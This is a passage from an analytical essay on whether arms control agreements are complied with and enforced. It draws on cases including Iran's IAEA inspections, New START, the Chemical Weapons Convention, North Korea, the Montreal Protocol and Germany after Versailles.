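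Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum that month. The IAEA said the memorandum required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. By 9 July the United States and Iran were exchanging fire again (ABC News). In September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The board had delayed this for fifteen months in the hope that Iran would cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

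As of early December 2026, Bushehr is the only major site in Iran that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can enter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected nowhere else in the previous quarter and that Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

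The main worry is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which would be enough for about ten bombs, at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each, if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot say where the material is or how much of it survived. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants, a judgement that must rest largely on satellite images.

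Iran's safeguards agreement is legally binding, and the IAEA says Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Yet inspectors saw far more in 2017, under a political commitment, than they do now under a treaty obligation and six Security Council resolutions. In a statement to IAEA members, Iran argued that inspection findings could reach the United States and help it plan attacks (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). It also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran's argument may be partly an excuse, but it is also an extreme case of the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

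There is some evidence that legal force does help. When Iran cut back cooperation in February 2021, it dropped the checks it regarded as voluntary but kept admitting inspectors under the safeguards agreement for more than four years, until the bombing. Two days before the UN sanctions returned in September 2025, Iran's president said the country would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response. Iran seems to have been reluctant to cooperate less than the binding agreement required, though it may also have feared that leaving the treaty would bring an attack.

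### A treaty with no inspectors of its own

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. He would have been content with that announcement and similar cuts by Russia, but the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, wanted a legally binding document. In May 2002 they signed the Moscow Treaty, which runs to about 500 words and repeats Bush's numbers.

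Each country had to be within the range by 31 December 2012, and the treaty expired the same day. It set no schedule and did not define a deployed warhead. The parties could store the warheads they removed, and either could withdraw on three months' notice. The US Senate approved it by 95 votes to none.

The Moscow Treaty relied on the existing START I inspections, which suited it poorly because START I credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many an individual missile carried, while the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually deployed. START I expired in December 2009 and New START took effect in February 2011, so for fourteen months the United States and Russia had a binding limit on their warheads but no inspections to check it.

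Nothing suggests that either side took advantage. The United States had got below 2,200 warheads in early 2009, almost four years before the deadline. When the two countries exchanged data under New START in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and the United States 1,800. New START counted warheads differently, but both figures were well below the old limit.

The treaty was shallow, though, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use the word. Bush had chosen the American number before there was a treaty, and Russia was retiring old missiles that it could not afford to replace. Putin gained a promise that would still bind Bush's successor, but that successor wanted deeper cuts, so the promise was never tested.

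### Cuts with neither law nor inspectors

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and in January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them.

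Both sides moved fast. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons stationed in other former Soviet republics, and by July the United States had finished withdrawing its own from ships and from land bases abroad. START I, by comparison, took nine years to negotiate. A treaty on tactical weapons would have needed rules for counting warheads small enough to fit in an artillery shell, kept in bunkers that neither side let the other enter. Gorbachev might have been out of office before the negotiators had agreed on a definition. (He resigned that December.)

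The drawback of this speed became clear later. Russia never published figures that outsiders could check, and since 2004 American officials have complained that it kept some warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. Most outside estimates still put Russia's tactical warheads of all kinds at between 1,000 and 2,000, but without an agreed starting number nobody can tell how much of the promise it kept. Making the promise legally binding would not have settled that dispute, though inspections might have.

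Neither government badly wanted to keep the weapons it was giving up. The Soviet leadership feared losing control of its weapons, and American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once Soviet troops were leaving. The episode is good evidence that informal cuts can be quick when both sides want them, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one side was tempted to cheat.

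### What the statistics show

A handful of cases is too few to separate the effect of law from other factors, so researchers have tried larger samples. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the quantitative research on treaties among three or more countries. The researchers searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies, but only 82 reported results in enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, one of the researchers told Nautilus.

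The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty lowers something by 10 points with a standard error of 5, Z is 2. Z is also 2 if the reduction is 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. A high Z therefore means that an effect probably exists, but it is weaker evidence of the effect's size.

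Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what they were meant to do. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled effect was indistinguishable from zero. The team then tested whether treaties in those five areas had better results if they included procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. According to the protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had planned to compare treaties by enforcement before starting the study, which makes a chance finding less likely.

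This result is consistent with Iklé's argument. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalty clause would be more a sign of commitment than a cause of it. The finding on oversight also has limited bearing on weapons, because oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads governments' reports, not inspectors living at a missile factory. The review left out treaties between only two countries, which include most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

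The most direct evidence on legal force comes from the timing of treaty effects. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force, when the obligation begins, found none. The researchers infer that treaties work more through negotiation and social pressure than through law. Another possibility is that governments change their policies early so that they can comply. A study that starts at ratification would then treat those changes as part of the baseline and miss an effect of the coming obligation.

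### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

Some treaties seemed to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, differences in which governments join distort the comparison between members and non-members.

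The distortion can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose that 60 out of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, while the other 40 are tempted and each has a 20 per cent chance. Then 54 of the uninterested states and 16 of the tempted ones join a treaty that has no effect. On average, 5 per cent of the members will start a programme, against 16 per cent of the outsiders, so the treaty will appear to cut the risk by two-thirds.

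Two articles in the same 2005 issue of the *American Political Science Review* disagreed about how to correct for this. They concerned a provision of the International Monetary Fund's charter under which members promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that governments that accepted the provision imposed fewer restrictions than those that did not. Jana von Stein replied that the IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting. On her account, the rule mostly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply. She estimated the decision to accept and later behaviour together, so that an unmeasured trait, such as a finance minister's determination, could influence both. Most of the apparent effect of the legal commitment then disappeared.

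Simmons and Daniel Hopkins agreed that selection was a real problem but objected that von Stein's model depended on assumptions about unmeasured traits that nobody could check against data. They instead used matching, comparing each government that accepted the rule with one that had not but had looked similar beforehand, and still found that acceptance reduced restrictions. But matching can pair governments only on traits that researchers have measured, so it cannot account for a finance minister's determination if no dataset records it.

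This matters more for weapons than for payments, because a government's real intentions about nuclear weapons are among its best-kept secrets. In a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for those intentions by estimating governments' preferences from their records of joining other treaties. They then compared states with similar estimated preferences inside and outside the treaty, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

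That is probably the best statistical evidence that a control agreement restrains states that would otherwise have been tempted. But nearly every state has joined the treaty, which leaves few outsiders to compare with, and few states have ever pursued the bomb. The treaty also combines a legal duty with IAEA safeguards and pressure from the great powers, and the study cannot show which of these restrains states.

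### Would a treaty have kept the United States in the Iran deal?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the Obama administration helped to doom the Iran nuclear deal by making it a political commitment instead of sending it to the Senate. Some people thought the deal was binding anyway. Iran's foreign minister had said an American repudiation would be a blatant violation of international law, and some European officials pointed to the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) concludes that the question has no clear answer, because the resolution "calls upon" states to support the deal and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates a duty.

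A treaty would almost certainly have had an exit clause. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and Bush used the ABM clause in 2001 and Trump the INF clause in 2019. Six months' notice given on 8 May 2018 would have expired on 8 November. Washington gave companies up to 180 days, ending on 4 November, to wind down their business with Iran, so a standard clause would have delayed the sanctions by four days.

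A stricter withdrawal clause might have delayed the US exit from the Iran deal. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris climate agreement, but he could not complete the withdrawal until November 2020, because a party had to be a member for three years before giving notice and then wait another year. If the Iran deal had contained the same terms, the United States could not have left before January 2020, four years after the deal took effect. Iran would have had another twenty months of sanctions relief, but Trump would still have had a year in office in which to leave.

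Legal form might have mattered more in domestic law. Congress had left the sanctions laws in place and allowed the president to waive them, so Trump could restore the sanctions on his own authority. If Congress had repealed those laws to carry out a treaty, he would have needed other legal grounds, though his emergency powers might well have supplied them. The treaty itself would have been a weaker obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have long claimed the right to leave treaties without Congress, and that courts have declined to rule on it. Lipson thinks treaties are meant to make breaking a commitment more damaging to a state's reputation, but leaving under an exit clause would not have been a breach, so it would not have done that damage.

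I think *Elements of Its Own Demise* is strongest on political support. A deal that two-thirds of the Senate had approved would have been harder to leave, because Republican senators would have had to disown their votes. But only 42 senators backed the deal in the September 2015 test vote on blocking it, and a treaty needs 67. Obama's realistic options were a political commitment, a much tougher deal that Iran might have refused, or no deal.

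## Can anyone punish the strongest party?

When the United States left the Iran deal, no other party could do much to punish it. Under the enforcement view, parties comply because they expect punishment, so a party too strong to punish should comply only while it likes the terms. The power-based view predicts the same.

Injured states can punish a violator in three ways. The simplest is reciprocal withdrawal, in which they stop keeping their own side of the agreement. They need nobody's permission, but it works only if the violator values what it would lose. In the missile example, complying is worth 3, cheating alone 5 and an arms race 1, so the other side has to punish at least half of all violations to deter cheating. A richer state might get 2.5 from the race because it expects to come out ahead. The other side would then have to punish at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 80 per cent, of violations.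 If the race is worth 3 to the richer state, even certain punishment leaves it no worse off than complying.

A coalition can also restrict the violator's trade and finance. That costs the coalition's own companies money, and a large target can usually find other customers.

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. That rule does not apply to votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto either measure against itself.

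### New START's limits and inspections

New START is the best test of reciprocal withdrawal between equals, because it was legally binding, had its own inspections and set the same limits for both parties. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers in total. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to slow a breakout by keeping either side from storing many spare launchers.

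Twice a year each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile had its own identifier, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites track it. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. There the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

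Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had overloaded one in fifty, the chance would have been 18 per cent. The inspections were much more likely to expose a large violation than a small one, and American planners worried about large ones.

Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, when Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350. The Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications by then. The final totals were 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications.

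### Suspension

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic, though they kept exchanging data. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022. Russia refused, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to American sites, and then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission, the Arms Control Association reported. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Putin cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict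 a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia also had an older complaint about how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, but no court ruled on it.

The United States responded with a mild form of reciprocal withdrawal. The U.S. State Department (2023) announced four countermeasures, which it described as "proportionate" and "reversible". The United States withheld its twice-yearly data, its notifications and its missile-test data, and stopped admitting Russian inspectors. It kept to the limits and offered to restore everything if Russia did the same.

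Russia never took up the offer. It had already accepted the loss of inspections, and it probably needed the American data less than the United States needed the Russian data, because Congress debates American nuclear forces in public. The United States published its own totals anyway in May 2023.

New START's limits held better than its inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security.

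Public estimates can make compliance look worse. SIPRI's estimate of Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. But its estimate for the United States was about 1,770 throughout, including years when the country was within the treaty limit. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were stored for it at its base, and SIPRI does not use that rule.

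### What is left in December 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called it a "good idea", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials wanted a new one that would cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it says they should cut first.

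On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, but a State Department official said later that month that he knew of no such arrangement, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Russia's pledge is therefore a conditional political commitment without inspections or a matching American promise.

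The United States and Russia could each deploy more nuclear weapons quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers. Hundreds of them are at the bomber bases and could be loaded within days or weeks, while others would have to come from central storage. Over many months, the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Since each could respond in kind, neither would keep a lead for long.

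Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration contains no limits or dates. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations are under way in any format. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with both the United States and China, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого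 возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

The three leaders agreed more easily about courts. In their declaration, they warn that the International Criminal Court, which has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023, "must not abuse" its jurisdiction, and they stress the immunity of state officials.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Eight of them declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes in all, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that all of it was destroyed. The final deadline was April 2012, but the two largest holders, Russia and the United States, finished in 2017 and 2023. The other members could not have forced them to hurry, and in 2011 they settled for closer reporting. Much of the American delay came from cost and from local opposition to incinerators,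 and Chayes and Chayes think punishment cannot cure this sort of violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which no member has ever requested. The host country has no right to refuse one, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host can still cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see, and up to 108 hours may pass between their arrival in the country and their entry to the site. A government that requested an inspection would have to reveal some of its intelligence.

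Syria had not joined the convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Coercion worked here because the threat was credible and a permanent member of the Security Council helped arrange the terms.

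Syrian forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed them for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria earlier that year, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base without the UN Security Council's approval, and struck again with Britain and France a year later.

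Nobody has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted to let the organisation itself name the users of chemical weapons. Its investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for attacks in 2017 and 2018, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension did little harm to a government fighting for survival with Russian help. Inspectors got wider access only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024. They suspect that it left more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons.

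Russia itself faces similar accusations. In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet scientists developed, poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury and later killed a local woman. In 2020 a Novichok agent nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids in war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Russia denies all these accusations.

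More than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack, and several imposed sanctions. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. But through 2025 the members had not suspended Russia's vote, although they had suspended Syria's. The charges against Russia are less fully proven than those against Syria, so power may not be the only reason for the difference.

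### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow controlled the means to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

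The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, ignored Ukraine's request for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, and launched a full invasion in February 2022. It vetoed Security Council resolutions both times.

Lawyers dispute whether the memorandum is legally binding. The answer would have made little difference, since the UN Charter, which certainly binds Russia, also forbids it to invade a neighbour. The more serious weakness was that Ukraine permanently gave up its warheads in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time, so Ukraine had nothing left to withdraw if Russia broke it.

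A coalition of Western governments and Japan responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by freezing about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, banning many exports and sending Ukraine weapons. Russia's economy shrank by only 1 or 2 per cent in 2022 and grew the next year, partly because China and India bought more of its oil. The sanctions and weapons increased Russia's losses but did not persuade it to end the war. They may still affect how much other governments expect to lose by invading a country, but this is hard to measure.

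### North Korea's exit

North Korea was far weaker than Russia, and the Security Council still failed to stop it. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would be out of the treaty the next day.

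The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. The other members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid, and the chairs of their conferences have kept North Korea's nameplate in their custody without settling the question.

The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action because China and Russia opposed sanctions. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006, three years and nine months after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had publicly announced its withdrawal and expelled the inspectors, so detection was not the problem. The Council faced Iklé's question of what to do after detection, and did not answer it until after the test.

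The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. By 2017, after five more tests, it had banned most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. Nearly all of the country's trade was with China, which wanted North Korea to stop testing but not to collapse, so the effect of the sanctions depended mostly on how strictly China enforced them at the border. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. By 2025 SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

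### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and production of CFCs has almost ended. The first cuts required little of most producers, as Downs and colleagues noted, but the parties later agreed to a full phase-out. This required much more of poorer countries where people were just beginning to buy refrigerators.

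The protocol bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals, and some products that contain them, with outsiders. A country that stayed out would therefore lose both suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. This is close to Gruber's logic, in which the members make staying out worse than it used to be. But in 1990 the richer members also agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries, which also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such a fund. In the machine-tool example, the winners could have compensated the loser but had no reason to. Here the richer members had a reason, because China and India could have undone the others' cuts by making the chemicals themselves.

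Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee of ten parties handles violations. Any party can report another, and a state can report itself. The committee usually asks for a plan with dates and recommends help. If that fails, the full membership can suspend the violator's trading rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia admitted it could not meet the date for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties offered it financial help and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it closed its production in 2000 with money from foreign donors. Few other treaties have brought a permanent member of the Security Council back into compliance.

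Air sampling revealed the most serious violation on record. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Investigators from a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

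China's government raided factories, destroyed illegal stocks and increased penalties. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, and by the end of that year China's had returned to about their level before the rise. Nobody imposed sanctions. The violation had gone undetected for about five years, partly because few monitoring stations were close enough to the source. But the evidence came from outside China's borders, so the government could not block it by refusing access.

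### What separates the cases

China's strength did not prevent a remedy for CFC-11. The Chinese government gained little from the illegal foam trade and could stop it without giving up anything it valued. Russia was in a similar position in 1995, when its main difficulty was money. In other cases, the Syrian and North Korean governments thought their weapons protected them from being overthrown, and Russia wanted territory.

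| Violation | What it was worth to the government | Who could block a collective response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian CFC production, 1990s | Little, once donors paid | No single state | Production ended |
| Chinese CFC-11, about 2012–2018 | Little | No single state | Emissions fell within about a year |
| Syrian chemical attacks | Help in a civil war | Russia, in the Security Council | Attacks continued for years |
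| North Korean bomb | Protection from attack | China and Russia, in the Security Council | About 50 warheads |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine | Territory and influence | Russia itself | Sanctions, and a long war |

The pattern is suggestive, but five cases cannot show which explanation mattered more, because in all three failures the violator badly wanted what it was doing and also had a veto on its side. Syria in 2013 suggests that the veto matters a good deal. The government valued its chemical arsenal then too, but it gave up most of it when the United States was ready to use force and Russia backed the terms.

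Members of the Montreal Protocol can punish countries outside the treaty at little cost to themselves. Companies that sold CFC substitutes gained when their governments refused to trade with outsiders, whereas European households paid more for energy when their governments cut purchases of Russian gas.

### Is reciprocity enough between equals?

Lamberth and Scharre would expect rivals of equal strength not to need a court or a coalition to enforce an agreement, because each can respond in kind. New START partly supports this. For almost three years after Russia suspended the treaty, with no inspectors in either country, neither side rushed to exceed the limits. Each had the warheads to do so and knew the other could follow. Both had also planned their forces around the limits, so some of the restraint may have been inertia.

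Reciprocity did much less for the inspections. The United States withheld its own data in retaliation, which carried little risk, but Russia could do without the data and did not change its mind. Both governments then knew less about each other. Washington could have raised the penalty by exceeding the warhead limit, but it would then have lost the part of the treaty that still worked.

It could not save the treaty from a third country either. Suppose mutual restraint with Russia is worth 3 to the United States, but falls to 2 as China's arsenal grows. By the earlier formula, the chance of punishment needed to keep Washington within the limits rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and if the value falls to 1, it reaches 100 per cent. Even if Russia complied perfectly and threatened to retaliate every time, the limits would stop constraining Washington, because the agreement's value to the United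 States depends partly on China, which never joined it.

The INF Treaty is another warning, because it collapsed over one Russian missile even though the United States and Russia were equal under it. Russia had neighbours in range of that missile and the United States did not, so an American missile of the same type was useful only if an ally agreed to host it. Two states with equal numbers of warheads can still be unequal in the weapon that one of them wants to build. The United States and Russia are most evenly matched in long-range warheads, which may be why the limits on those lasted longest.

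## Do unequal terms last?

New START set the same limits for Russia and the United States, but many other control agreements give some parties more than others. There is good reason to expect unequal agreements to break down, because a state that gets less from an agreement has less to lose by cheating. In the missile example, if poor terms lower the agreement's value to a state from 3 to 2, the chance of punishment needed to deter cheating rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

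But a much stronger party can also punish harder. If a caught cheater gets −1 instead of 1, the threshold for the state on poor terms falls to (5 − 2)/(5 + 1), which is 50 per cent again. Unequal terms could then last as long as equal ones, provided the strong party stays ready to punish cheating. Gruber would expect weaker states to accept such terms as long as leaving would be worse, while Ikenberry would expect them to look for a way out.

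### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and abolished conscription, according to *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* from German History in Documents and Images. It also banned German tanks, military aircraft and submarines, and left the navy six old battleships.

The victors had different reasons for wanting these limits. Fred Tanner writes in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a 1992 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that disarming Germany had not been an Allied aim during the war. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, was campaigning to end conscription, and a disarmed Germany would let him bring the army home. Marshal Foch, the French commander, opposed disarmament at first because it would weaken the case for keeping Allied troops in Germany. President Wilson saw disarmament as a punishment.

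Before the armistice, Germany accepted Wilson's Fourteen Points as the basis for peace. One of them called for the reduction of national armaments, and Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, read this as an obligation on both sides. The Treaty of Versailles stated that Germany's limits would make a general limitation of armaments possible. No general limitation followed on land or in the air, so German governments could claim for the next fifteen years that the victors had broken their side of the agreement.

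Under the articles reproduced in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, three Allied inspection commissions, for the army, navy and air force, could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany had to hand over documents, supply the labour for destroying its weapons, and pay the commissions' costs, which came to nearly 29 million gold marks. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards give its inspectors far narrower rights.

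Although German officers and officials hid weapons and trained men outside the army, the inspectors oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany then stopped cooperating with inspections. The army commission made a general inspection of the country in the winter of 1924–25. Its report accused Germany of obstruction, secret military training of young people and hiding surplus arms, according to *Arms in Germany* (1925), a Reuters dispatch in the Auckland Star. The Allies kept their troops in Cologne a year longer than planned.

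Britain and France then let the inspections end, although they knew that Germany was still violating the treaty. They did not want to spoil the settlement they had reached with Germany at Locarno in October 1925. The army commission, the last of the three, left on 31 January 1927. Foch announced that Germany had met all its obligations to disarm. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but that the Allies thought Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe. Two months earlier, the *Manchester Guardian* had revealed the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union.

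After that, only the League of Nations could order an investigation, and it never did. Germany trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, and developed submarines through a Dutch company. These programmes were small, but they preserved skills that the Allies had hoped to eliminate.

Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. In December 1932 the main victors accepted in principle that Germany had a right to equality in armaments, and Hitler became chancellor the next month. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription to build an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned this breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, far above the treaty's limit.

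Germans resented the Versailles terms in both 1920 and 1935, so resentment cannot explain why the limits collapsed when they did. The Allies had become less willing to act, partly because of the terms themselves. Many people in Britain had come to think the treaty unfair, and the Ruhr occupation had been expensive and had isolated France. Unequal terms can therefore weaken an agreement both by giving the weaker party a reason to cheat and by making the stronger parties reluctant to punish it.

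### Other defeated states

Democracies have imposed some disarmament on their enemies after every major victory since 1815, according to the publisher's description of Towle's *Enforced Disarmament* (1997). Tanner thinks that coercion prevents such limits from turning into lasting agreements. The cases in his volume show a wider range of outcomes:

| Limits | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Italy, 1947 | The Western powers revised them in the early 1950s because they wanted Italy's help in the Cold War |
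| Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, 1947 | The three countries broke them blatantly as Moscow prepared for war against Yugoslavia |
| West Germany, 1954 | Its allies ended the last controls in 1986 |
| Finland, 1947 | Finland reinterpreted them to buy missiles and shed the rest in 1990 |
| Austria, 1955 | Austria shed them at the end of the Cold War |

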